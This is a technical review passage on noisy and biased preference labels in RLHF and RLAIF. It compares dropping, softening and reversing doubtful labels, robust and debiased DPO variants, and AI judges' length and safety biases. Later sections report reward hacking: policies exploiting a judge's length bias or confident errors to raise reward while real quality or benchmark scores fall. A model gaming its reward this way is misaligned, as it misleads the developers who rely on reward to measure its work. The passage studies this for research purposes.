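Most direct comparisons favour dropping doubtful labels over reversing them. Reversal works only if a developer can tell wrong labels from difficult ones, which is often impossible with current methods. Softening does less harm when a doubted label is actually correct, but its measured benefits are small. Much of the evidence comes from human labels or from errors that researchers added on purpose, so these findings may not hold for an AI judge's errors.

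The choice matters most for stored preference data. A stored dataset usually has one pair of responses per prompt and one label per pair, so developers can't look for preference cycles or count repeated votes and have to rely on other signs of error.

### Signs of a doubtful label

| Sign | What marks a label as doubtful | What else can cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Judge confidence | The judge gives the winner a probability near 0.5 | The responses are almost equally good |
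| Order of responses | The verdict changes when the responses swap places | The responses are almost equally good |
| Reward gap | A reward model scores the labelled loser higher | The reward model is wrong |
| Training loss | A model struggles to fit the label | The label is correct but the pair is unusual |
| Disagreement | Two models favour different responses | One of the models is weak |

The first two signs come from the judge that produced the label. Suppose it picked C, the padded leap-year answer with a false claim, over B, the short correct one. If the judge was unsure, its probabilities or a second call with the answers swapped may show that. If it makes the same error every time, the label will pass both checks. A reward model might still score B higher, because it has learned from thousands of other pairs that false claims usually lose. The last three signs can thus detect errors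 specific to one pair, but they fail if the labels on the other pairs share the same bias.

Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Two Minds Better Than One*, trained a reward model for several passes over HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human-labelled dialogues, and recorded its loss on each pair. Most pairs had a low, stable loss. Some had a high loss throughout, and others had a loss that swung widely from pass to pass. When the researchers read examples from the last group, they found many pairs that people would struggle to rank. They then trained one reward model on a low-loss half of the data and another on all of it. The model trained on the low-loss half produced the better policy.

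### Dropping doubtful pairs

The simplest filter has the model judge each pair in both orders and discards the pair if the verdicts conflict. *Online Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-augmented Feedback from Large Language Model* (Tu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a simulated robot arm. GPT-4o-mini read text descriptions of two movements and picked the better one, and the researchers checked its labels against the simulator's reward. The filter raised label accuracy from 58.2% to 64.8%.

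That is about what one would expect from removing random errors alone. If each call is right 58.2% of the time, independently of the other, two matching verdicts are right with probability

$$\frac{0.582^2}{0.582^2 + 0.418^2} = 0.66$$

and the calls conflict on about 49% of pairs. On these assumptions, the filter would discard nearly half the data and still leave a third of the remaining labels wrong. The robot's policy improved with the filter but still failed its task.

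Tu and colleagues also tried keeping the conflicting pairs with a label of 0.5, and report that discarding them made reward training more efficient. A label of 0.5 trains the reward model to give both responses the same score, which is right for a near-tie but wrong if the judge missed a real difference. If the reward model has learned from other pairs that B beats C with probability 0.8, a label of 0.5 pulls that estimate towards 0.5, whereas dropping the pair leaves it unchanged. Early in training the robot's movements were all poor and GPT-4o-mini could seldom tell them apart, so many of its conflicting verdicts probably came from missed differences. Conflicting verdicts on two good essays may more often reflect a real tie, and a label of 0.5 could work better there.

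Filtering by training loss has a different weakness. Once a model has memorised a wrong label, its loss on that pair is low and the label looks correct. Zhang and colleagues address this with Collaborative Reward Modeling (CRM), which trains two reward models side by side:

1. Each model calculates the probability it gives to the labelled winner of every pair in a batch.
2. It keeps the pairs with the highest probabilities and discards a share equal to the estimated error rate.
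3. Each model trains on the pairs that the other one kept.

If one model has memorised an error that the other hasn't, the second model can stop the first from training on it again. CRM also presents easy pairs before hard ones to keep the two models at a similar level.

CRM was tested on human and AI labels, some of which had been reversed at random. With 20% of the labels reversed, it averaged 74.2% accuracy across five tests, compared with 67.8% for an ordinary reward model. It also led by about four points when no labels were reversed, which suggests that it removed some errors or unhelpful pairs already in the data. The policy trained with CRM won 44% of its comparisons on helpfulness and lost 14%, while the one trained with the ordinary reward model won 32% and lost 25%. These results are encouraging, but random reversals suit this method well because they contradict the pattern in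 the rest of the data, which makes them hard for a reward model to fit. A judge's systematic errors form their own pattern, which both models could learn.

### Softening labels

Softening keeps the pair but lowers the confidence that training aims for. If $z$ is the amount by which a policy or reward model favours the labelled winner, and $t$ is the soft label, the loss is

$$-t\log\sigma(z) - (1-t)\log\sigma(-z)$$

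The loss is smallest when $\sigma(z) = t$. With a hard label, $t$ is 1, so a larger $z$ always lowers the loss, but with a soft label of 0.6, the loss starts to rise once $z$ passes about 0.41.

The judge's token probabilities can provide a different target $t$ for each pair. If the judge writes out its reasoning first, the share of several votes that favor a response is a better source. Label smoothing needs no such information from the judge. It gives every label the same target, such as 0.9, whether the pair is clear or doubtful.

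*Spread Preference Annotation* (SPA; Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2024) softened only the labels that looked doubtful. It first used DPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on 2,000 labelled pairs from UltraFeedback. The model then wrote new pairs of responses and labelled them itself, according to which response had gained more probability relative to the starting model. In the next round of training, SPA lowered the target from 1 to 0.9 for the 10% of labels in which the model had least confidence. The paper calls this self-refinement, but the method never reverses a label. The paper also describes the first 2,000 labels as human, although UltraFeedback's labels come from an AI judge.

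SPA exaggerated the difference between the current model and the reference model so that the confidence estimate would depend less on the model that produced the labels. This imitates a model that has trained for longer, with almost no extra computation. The table shows win rates against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.0.

| Method | Win rate | Win rate adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on the first 2,000 labels | 7.7% | 9.0% |
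| Adding self-labelled pairs | 19.9% | 14.4% |
| Also softening the least confident labels | 19.9% | 14.7% |
| Also exaggerating the difference between models | 21.1% | 15.4% |

Nearly all of the gain came from the extra pairs. Softening and the better confidence estimate together added about one point. Across three runs of SPA with different starting labels, the adjusted win rate had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, so the gain on that measure could be chance. The unadjusted rate varied much less. SPA also softened the labels only slightly. It moved a tenth of the targets from 1 to 0.9, which leaves a wrong label with most of its influence.

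### Correcting the loss instead of the labels

Robust DPO, which Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan introduced in 2024, keeps every label and tries to cancel the average effect of flips. Let $L(w,l)$ be the DPO loss for a label as given, and $L(l,w)$ the loss for the same pair with the label reversed. If each label flips with probability $e$, the robust loss is

$$L_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-e)\,L(w,l) - e\,L(l,w)}{1-2e}$$

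Of the leap-year answers B and C, B is better. Suppose the flip rate is 20% and the policy favours B by $z = 1$. The ordinary DPO loss is 0.313 if B is the labelled winner and 1.313 if C is.

- With the correct label, the robust loss is (0.8 × 0.313 − 0.2 × 1.313) / 0.6 = −0.020.
- With the flipped label, it is (0.8 × 1.313 − 0.2 × 0.313) / 0.6 = 1.647.

The label is correct 80% of the time, so the average robust loss is 0.8 × (−0.020) + 0.2 × 1.647 = 0.313. This equals the loss from an error-free label, which is why statisticians call the robust loss unbiased.

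The guarantee applies to the average over many labels, but a stored pair usually has only one. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compares the weight that different losses give a single pair. Label smoothing subtracts $e$ from ordinary DPO's weight of $\sigma(-z)$, and robust DPO adds $e/(1-2e)$ to it. The table extends the earlier example, in which 10% of the labels are wrong and the policy favours the better response in each pair by 2.

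| Loss | Weight of a correct label | Weight of a wrong label | Wrong labels' share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.12 | 0.88 | 45% |
| Label smoothing | 0.02 | 0.78 | 82% |
| Robust DPO | 0.24 | 1.01 | 31% |

Label smoothing gives wrong labels most of the weight at this point because the correct pairs have almost reached their target of 0.9. Its advantage is that it stops raising the policy's confidence in a wrong label at 0.9. Robust DPO gives wrong labels a smaller share of the weight, but its loss on a single pair has no minimum, because $L(l,w)$ enters with a minus sign and grows without limit as the policy becomes more certain. A large model that can memorise individual pairs will therefore keep becoming more certain of the wrong labels as well as the correct ones.

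Robust DPO also needs the right value of $e$. If the true flip rate is $t$, the average loss on B and C becomes

$$\frac{(1-t-e)\,L(B,C) + (t-e)\,L(C,B)}{1-2e}$$

Suppose $t$ is 20%. If the developer assumes 10%, the result matches ordinary DPO with 12.5% wrong labels, so the correction removes only part of the noise. If the developer assumes 30%, the second term becomes negative, and even the average loss keeps falling without limit as the model becomes more certain.

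Knowing the average flip rate isn't enough to correct the labels properly if the rate varies across pairs. Suppose the labels are always right for half the pairs and wrong 40% of the time for the other half. The average is 20%, but applying that rate to every pair overcorrects the first half and undercorrects the second, where training proceeds as if a third of the labels were still wrong.

Xu and colleagues built FA-DPO for this situation. It predicts a separate flip rate for each pair from features such as response length. They tested it by reversing labels on pairs with particular features. With 40% of the labels reversed, robust DPO was less accurate than plain DPO in three of four tests. FA-DPO's accuracy in those four tests ranged from 71% to 99%, while no other method exceeded 67%. But the artificial errors came from a formula based partly on length, and FA-DPO used length to predict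 them. An AI judge's errors may depend on properties that are much harder to measure, such as whether a response contains a subtle mistake.

### Reversing labels during training

*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, August 2026) uses the policy's own preferences during training to decide whether to follow, reverse or neutralise each label. For each pair, it measures how strongly the policy prefers the labelled winner, $z$, then subtracts the recent average of $z$ and divides by its recent standard deviation. It treats a high result as evidence that the label is correct, a low result as evidence that it is reversed, and a result near zero as evidence that the pair is close to a tie.

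PLC-DPO turns these three kinds of evidence into weights that add up to one. The loss is then a weighted mix of ordinary DPO, DPO with the label reversed, and a term that pulls $z$ towards zero. Training begins with ordinary DPO because the policy hasn't yet learned anything that could contradict a label. After that, the method makes larger corrections where one of the three weights clearly dominates.

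To test detection, the researchers reversed 20% of UltraFeedback's AI labels at random. The reversal weight averaged 0.47 for the reversed labels and 0.20 for the others. Its AUROC was 0.731, meaning that a randomly chosen reversed label had a higher weight than a randomly chosen untouched one 73.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

This is useful information but a weak basis for reversing labels. The untouched labels outnumbered the reversed ones four to one, so they received about 62% of the total reversal weight. Some of the untouched labels were probably already wrong. An independent reward model disagreed with 22.9% of the original labels in a held-out sample, and PLC-DPO's reversal weight predicted these disagreements with an AUROC of 0.779.

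Detection was much worse when the researchers reversed labels on hard pairs. At a reversal rate of 20%, the AUROC was 0.493, no better than guessing. At 5% it was 0.293, so PLC-DPO usually rated a reversed label as less likely to be wrong than an untouched one, possibly because the policy already disagreed with the original label on many hard pairs and so agreed with the reversed one. Poor detection on hard pairs matters for AI feedback because judges make more errors on them.

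PLC-DPO still produced good policies, winning an average of 60.5% of comparisons with plain DPO across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark. The next-best method won 55.5%. The table compares PLC-DPO with ROPO, which filters doubtful pairs and gives uncertain ones less weight. A score of 50 means a method did as well as plain DPO trained on the same labels.

| Dataset | Labels reversed | PLC-DPO | ROPO |
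|---|---|---|---|
| Nectar | None | 50.0 | 25.9 |
| Nectar | 20% | 56.5 | 56.5 |
| Nectar | 30% | 72.3 | 69.3 |
| ORPO-mix | None | 50.9 | 50.3 |
| ORPO-mix | 20% | 60.5 | 62.0 |
| ORPO-mix | 30% | 69.5 | 68.7 |

PLC-DPO and ROPO performed about equally when 20% or 30% of labels had been reversed, so correcting labels had no clear advantage over filtering them. PLC-DPO was much safer on the original Nectar labels, where ROPO did serious damage. Without added errors, neither method noticeably improved on DPO on these two datasets, but both won about 60% of their comparisons with DPO on UltraFeedback. A reward model judged most of these comparisons, and most results come from single training runs.

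Reversal does seem to matter within PLC-DPO. On UltraFeedback without added errors, removing the option to reverse a label lowered the average win rate of a small Qwen policy from 59.0% to 51.6%. Removing the option to treat a pair as a tie lowered it by only 1.4 points.

### A benchmark of cleaning methods

*Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) is the broadest comparison. It tests 13 ways of cleaning preference data on four datasets: Anthropic-HH, UltraFeedback, PKU-SafeRLHF and HelpSteer2. The datasets include both human and AI labels, with no artificial errors added. The paper trains Llama-3-8B with DPO on each cleaned dataset, then scores the model's responses with a separate reward model.

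To find doubtful pairs, some methods had GPT-4o score both responses, some used the gap between reward model scores, and the rest used simple measures such as prompt complexity. The method with the highest average reward on all four datasets dropped a pair if most of six public reward models scored the labelled loser higher than the labelled winner. The table compares dropping these pairs with reversing their labels.

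| Dataset | No cleaning | Drop the pairs | Reverse the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 |

Five of the detection methods came in both versions, and dropping labels earned a higher reward than reversing them in 16 of the 20 comparisons across the four datasets. Yeh and Li examined 50 of the pairs that the six reward models had flagged in HelpSteer2 and found that many had a poor prompt, such as a bare greeting or a request to describe products without any product data. Neither response to such a prompt is worth imitating, so reversing the label doesn't help. Some flagged labels were already correct, so reversing them added errors.

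Cleaning made little difference on UltraFeedback, the dataset most relevant to RLAIF. Dropping pairs by majority vote raised the average reward by 0.14 for Llama-3-8B and changed it by −0.07 to +0.11 for four other models. The results on HelpSteer2 were no better overall, since Llama-3-8B gained 0.33 but the other four models gained nothing or got worse. On Anthropic-HH and PKU-SafeRLHF, the same method raised the average reward for all five models, by 0.66 to 2.71 points. UltraFeedback may have contained fewer careless errors to remove. The six reward models may also share the biases of its AI judge and so fail to detect that judge's errors. The benchmark can't separate these explanations because nobody knows which original labels were wrong.

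The results also count against robust DPO. Without cleaning, it earned a lower average reward than plain DPO on all four datasets. Dropping pairs by majority vote raised its reward every time, but it still scored below plain DPO trained on the uncleaned data. Yeh and Li do not report how much results varied between training runs, but a deficit on every dataset is unlikely to be chance.

Another option is to relabel doubtful pairs more carefully. The Skywork-Reward-V2 team, which released a family of reward models in 2025, had people verify a small set of labels. They found the verified pairs their current reward model got wrong, retrieved similar pairs from a much larger pool, and relabelled those with help from people and language models. This concentrates the expensive labels on the kinds of pairs the reward model gets wrong. They began with 40 million pairs and trained the final models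 on about 26 million.

### When AI judges reverse half the human labels

All of these remedies rely on most labels being correct. That was not the case when researchers had two Llama-3.1 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, relabel pairs from Anthropic's harmlessness data. The models reversed between 52% and 54% of the human labels, slightly more than the 50% that guessing would have reversed.

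The larger judge reversed the human preference on 53.9% of 5,000 pairs, which is more than five standard errors above 50%. Random errors can bring agreement down to 50% but not reliably below it, so the judge must have leaned slightly against the human preferences, and "noise" is a poor description of this result. The labelling method may be partly responsible, because it compared how likely the judge was to produce each response. A model can be more likely to produce a harmful answer than a refusal and still recognise that the refusal is safer.

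The researchers then trained a policy with 1 billion parameters on the 5,000 pairs labelled by the smaller judge. With plain DPO, the policy agreed with human labels on 49.4% of test pairs. Adding a filter that dropped every pair on which a separate reference model disagreed with the judge, and reweighting the rest, raised agreement to 60.1%, compared with 64.8% for plain DPO on the original human labels. The reference model had been fine-tuned on similar data, so if it learned from responses that people preferred, the filter reintroduced human judgments. On 10,000 pairs with human labels, the filter lowered agreement from 66.9% to 62.4%.

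Comparing the two judges pair by pair would help explain the reversals. If their choices were unrelated, they would agree on about half the pairs. Much higher agreement would mean they shared a standard or a bias that differed from the human one. Asking people to label the same pairs again would show how stable the human standard was. The judges' labels were almost worthless for predicting human preferences, but if the aim is to follow written principles, some of the human labels, rather than the judges', may need correcting.

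## What remains when the judge is consistently wrong?

Repeated judging, cycle removal and confidence filters leave systematic errors in place because they check the judge only against itself. Removing random errors can strengthen a bias, since the policy then gets a clearer signal in the wrong direction. Correcting a systematic error requires outside information, such as human labels or known answers. A correction based on human labels works best on responses like the ones people labelled, and training can move the policy away from such responses.

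### A judge that always prefers the longer answer

Of the four leap-year answers, A and B are correct, while C and D contain false claims. C is five paragraphs long. Suppose D has two paragraphs, A has three sentences and B has one. A judge that always picks the longer answer ranks them C, D, A, B, so four of its six labels are wrong.

| Answer | Advantage from correct labels | Advantage from length |
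|---|---|---|
| A | +1.34 | −0.45 |
| B | +0.45 | −1.34 |
| C | −0.45 | +1.34 |
| D | −1.34 | +0.45 |

Every advantage has the wrong sign, so training makes both false answers more likely. Taking five votes per pair or swapping the order of the answers gives the same six labels. TCR deletes nothing because the labels form no cycle. If the judge is sure that longer answers are better, a confidence filter also keeps every label.

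Voting reached this kind of limit in an older experiment. In *Generative Reward Models*, Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024) had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct judge held-out pairs from UltraFeedback. Even with a majority vote over 32 samples, it matched only 67.75% of the dataset's labels, while models trained on such labels matched 73% to 74%. Those labels come from another AI judge, so matching them does not prove that a judgment is correct.

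A panel of judges helps only if its members don't share the bias, and different models often make the same errors, though their length bias varies. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared five judges on pairs in which one response was an expanded version of the other. Three favoured the longer version, with bias scores of +0.24 to +0.44. GPT-4o was almost neutral at −0.04, and Claude slightly favoured the shorter version at −0.12. All five usually picked the longer response when the shorter one was incomplete. A developer can test a judge the same way by adding filler to responses and counting how often the padded version wins.

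### Why less noise can mean more bias

Most judges respond to quality as well as length. Suppose the longer response is better in two thirds of pairs, and the judge picks it in 90% of calls on those pairs. In the remaining third, the longer response is worse, but the judge still picks it in 60% of calls.

| | One vote | Five votes |
|---|---|---|
| Labels that are correct | 73% | 77% |
| Comparisons that the longer response wins | 80% | 89% |

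The longer response should win 67% of the time. Voting raises accuracy by three percentage points, but it also raises the longer response's excess win rate from 13 points to 22. A developer who measured only accuracy would see an improvement and miss the increased bias toward length.

When the judge is consistently wrong, the policy can learn to exploit the bias, earning more reward without doing its task better. This is a form of reward hacking. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes exploiting writing style, particularly length, as the most common form. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) points out that biases are easy to exploit because they are predictable. Random errors give the policy no pattern to learn.

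Leaving the noise in also weakens the correct part of the signal, so it is not a good remedy. But developers who denoise their labels should check how often padded responses win before and after.

### Confident errors in a safety judge

In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) studied confident errors in judges that score one response at a time. Their main judge, a commercial model called Jev, returns the probability that a response is harmful. The researchers counted a verdict as confident if Jev gave it a probability of at least 93%. A developer could accept the confident verdicts and send the rest to a stronger, more expensive judge.

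On 1,609 responses with human labels, Jev made 30 confident errors. All 30 were harmful responses that it judged safe, and they made up 11.2% of the 267 harmful responses. The errors were one-sided even though Jev's probabilities were well calibrated, differing from the actual frequencies by an average of only 1.4 percentage points.

Two other safety classifiers, Llama-Guard-3 and WildGuard, also missed 15 and 16 of these 30 cases, respectively. If errors were independent across classifiers, each would have missed only three or four.

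The researchers then trained two policies, of 7 and 8 billion parameters. For harmful prompts, the GRPO reward was the probability that a response was safe. A separate model, Qwen3Guard, identified harmful responses for measurement only. The table shows one run with Llama-3.1-8B.

| | First 50 steps | Steps 150–299 |
|---|---|---|
| Responses to harmful prompts that were harmful | 10.3% | 3.0% |
| Responses that were harmful and that Jev confidently passed | 1.48% | 0.54% |
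| Share of harmful responses that Jev confidently passed | 14.3% | 18.1% |

Training reduced both the harm that Jev could detect and the harm it confidently passed, but the detectable harm fell faster. Across 11 runs with this reward, the amount of confidently passed harm fell every time, significantly in seven, while its share of the remaining harm rose in nine. The share alone would misleadingly suggest that the policies were learning to exploit Jev's errors.

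The result depended on both the form of the reward and the judge. When the researchers replaced Jev's probability with a reward of 1 or 0, confidently passed harm rose by 1.5 and 1.7 points in the two runs, possibly because a binary reward gives the same score to a response with a 45% probability of harm as to one with 1%. When WildGuard supplied the reward, there was a significant rise in one of two runs as measured by a second model, but not as measured by Qwen3Guard.

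These amounts are probably too high. When people checked 60 responses that Jev had confidently passed and Qwen3Guard had flagged, the final labels marked only 13.3% as harmful. The two annotators also agreed only slightly more often than they would by chance, so some of Jev's apparent errors involve responses that people find hard to classify.

The figures from before training are the most useful for a developer who filters labels by confidence. A 93% threshold would keep about 1,297 of the 1,609 verdicts. Only 2.3% of those would be wrong, but every wrong one would reward a harmful response. Raising the threshold to 99% would cut the share of harmful responses that the judge confidently misses from 11.2% to 1.9%, but would send 63% of all responses to the stronger judge instead of 19%.

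Even a stronger judge may make the same errors. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 caught only one of ten responses that people had labelled harmful but the weaker judge had confidently passed. The sample is small, but the result suggests that people should review some confident verdicts as well as the doubtful ones.

### Correcting AI labels with human ones

A small set of human labels can show which way a judge leans and by how much. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, use such a set to estimate the effect of the bias on the DPO loss, then subtract it. Their method, debiased DPO (DDPO), takes $N$ pairs with AI labels only and $n$ pairs with both AI and human labels. The corrected loss is

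$$L_{\text{DDPO}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{AI only}} \ell_i(\hat z_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{both}} w_i\big[\ell_i(\hat z_i) - \ell_i(z_i)\big]$$

where $\ell_i$ is the DPO loss on pair $i$, $\hat z_i$ is the AI label and $z_i$ is the human label. The first sum is ordinary DPO on the AI labels. The second measures how much the loss changes when AI labels replace human ones. The weight $w_i$ allows for differences between the two sets of responses. A pair counts for more if the model that wrote the AI-labelled responses would be more likely to produce it.

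Suppose every pair resembles B and C, and the judge always picks C. As in the robust DPO example, the policy favours B by 1, so the loss is 1.313 when the label is C and 0.313 when it is B. The AI labels are all C, so their average loss is 1.313. People pick B in 90% of the pairs they label, so the average loss with their labels is 0.413. The estimated bias is the difference, 0.9. Subtracting it from 1.313 leaves 0.413, the loss that human labels would have given.

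Unlike robust DPO, this correction needs no assumed flip rate and works when the judge's errors are biased in one direction. But as with robust DPO, the loss on a single pair can fall without limit. When the person and the judge disagree, the bracket equals the amount by which the policy favours the person's choice, so a large policy could overfit those pairs.

The theory assumes that human preferences follow the Bradley-Terry formula and that the policy can represent the best solution. It also assumes that the AI-labelled and human-labelled responses overlap enough to keep the weights bounded. The human labels must represent the preferences the developer wants the policy to learn.

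The table shows win rates with a fifth of the pairs carrying trusted labels. Scores are comparable only within a row.

| Test | DPO on the mixed labels | DDPO | DPO with every label trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 40% random flips | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Dialogue, 40% random flips | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Dialogue, weaker model as judge | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |

In the first two tests, DDPO closed about 90% of the gap between the mixed labels and fully trusted ones, but the label errors had no common direction, so these tests are weak evidence about systematic bias. In the third, Qwen3-1.7B acted as the judge and the larger Qwen3-30B stood in for people. DDPO closed about 60% of the gap, which is probably a better estimate of how well it handles a real judge's errors. The larger model also scored the final policies, so the result measures agreement with that model and not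 with people.

The trusted labels alone might have produced much of DDPO's gain, but Xia and colleagues did not compare DDPO with a policy trained only on those labels. By Im and Li's formula, a label with a 40% chance of being wrong is worth about a twenty-fifth of a correct one. The AI labels on four fifths of the pairs would then be worth as much as trusted labels on about 3% of the pairs, and 20% of the pairs already had trusted labels.

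A similar correction for image generators, *DeDPO* (2026), reports results that match or exceed training on human labels alone.

### How many human labels does the correction need?

No fixed number is enough, because it depends on how often the judge and people disagree. Leaving out constants and errors in the weights, Xia and colleagues bound the policy's loss of reward by

$$\sqrt{\frac{v}{N}} + \sqrt{\frac{v\,\nu}{n}}$$

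where $v$ measures the complexity of the set of possible policies and $\nu$ is the disagreement rate. The two terms are equal when $n = \nu N$. With 100,000 AI labels, that means about 20,000 human labels at a disagreement rate of 20%, or 5,000 at 5%. Beyond that point, the number of AI labels limits the result more than the number of human ones does. Fewer human labels can still help, but halving the second term takes four times as many.

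With very few human labels, the correction may add more random error than it removes bias. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, show that a correction that removes all the bias generally retains random error from the human labels, however many AI labels the developer adds. They therefore apply only part of the correction. When AI labels are plentiful, the best strength for a single training update is

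$$a = \frac{B^2}{B^2 + S/n}$$

Here $a$ is the strength of the correction, where $a = 0$ relies on the AI labels and $a = 1$ removes the full bias. $B$ is the size of the bias in the update, $n$ is the number of human-labelled examples in the batch, and $S/n$ is the random error that a full correction would leave. If $n$ equals $S/B^2$, the best $a$ is 0.5, and with nine times as many human labels it is 0.9. Halving the bias quadruples the number of human labels needed for the same $a$.

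Frankel and colleagues report that their correction outperforms earlier ones when used with reward models, DPO and GRPO. However, their formula treats each update separately. Across many updates, bias accumulates while random errors partly cancel, so a long training run may need a stronger correction than the formula gives.

### Does the correction hold as the policy changes?

The correction can fail once the policy writes responses unlike those that people labelled. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how this failure happens when developers change which pairs they compare, and a changing policy has the same effect.

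For example, a judge might overstate the chance that padded responses win by 20 percentage points and understate the chance for responses with useful detail by the same amount. If people label equal numbers of each, the errors average zero and the judge appears unbiased. If the policy later writes padded responses 80% of the time and usefully detailed ones 20% of the time, the judge overstates their chance of winning by an average of 12 points.

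Du and colleagues propose choosing comparisons where human preferences are easy to distinguish from the judge's bias. In tests on Chatbot Arena data with 17 judges, this lowered the estimated loss in policy quality by 29.1% relative to a similar method that ignored the bias when choosing comparisons.

Xia and colleagues also propose an online method, debiased identity preference optimisation (DIPO), which recalculates the weights as the policy changes. It gives more weight to human-labelled responses that the current policy is more likely to write. This can track a moderate shift in the policy, but it can't supply labels for responses that people never saw.

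Reweighting also makes a fixed set of human labels less informative. Suppose padded responses make up 1% of the human-labelled data and 50% of the policy's current output. Each padded response must then count 50 times, and 2,000 human labels give about as much precision as 79 equally weighted ones. DIPO caps the weights to keep training stable, but in this example a cap of 10 would remove only a fifth of the bias on padded responses.

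DIPO's results were weaker than DDPO's when the errors came from a real model. In a summarisation test, two language models supplied the AI and "human" labels and agreed on 78% of pairs. DIPO won 79.0% of comparisons, compared with 77.6% without the correction and 84.3% with fully trusted labels. Giving the trusted labels extra weight raised its win rate to 82.4%. These runs made only one pass through the data, so they don't show how well the correction holds over longer training. Collecting new human labels on the policy's current responses should help, but it reduces the savings that led developers to use AI judges.

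### Checking labels against known answers

For some tasks, developers can correct the judge without asking people for preferences. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *HRLAIF*, used GPT-3.5 as a judge and found that it favoured detailed, stylish responses even when they were wrong. Its labels on multiple-choice questions were correct only 48% of the time. For those questions and for mathematics problems, they changed the labelling in three steps:

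1. The judge checks each response's final answer against the known answer.
2. Correct responses beat wrong ones, and wrong ones tie with one another.
3. The judge ranks the correct responses by the quality of their reasoning.

Accuracy rose from 58.6% to 68.4% across all tasks, with increases to 82% on multiple-choice questions and from 56% to 80% on mathematics. Labelling nine responses to a prompt cost 0.35 yuan on average, up from 0.32, while human labelling cost 6.3 yuan per pair.

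The researchers then trained one policy on the original labels and another on the improved ones, and had people evaluate both on 240 prompts.

| Policy | Satisfactory responses | Win rate against the starting policy |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 62.9% | 50.0% |
| Basic RLAIF | 58.3% | 58.1% |
| HRLAIF | 65.0% | 56.9% |

HRLAIF's gain over the starting policy is five responses, which could be due to chance. Its 16-response lead over basic RLAIF is more convincing, though HRLAIF also trained on 1,000 extra prompts meant to make it less harmful.

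People preferred basic RLAIF's responses to the starting policy's but found fewer of them satisfactory. Li and colleagues found that basic RLAIF won mainly by improving the style of answers that were already good, while the detail it added introduced errors in others. People can therefore favor some of the same surface qualities as an AI judge, and a correction based on human preferences would leave that bias in place. Asking people whether each response meets the request may reveal problems that asking which one they prefer does not.

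Checking final answers did not stop the policy from exploiting the remaining errors. With longer training, benchmark scores fell under both methods while the reward kept rising, though HRLAIF's scores took longer to fall.
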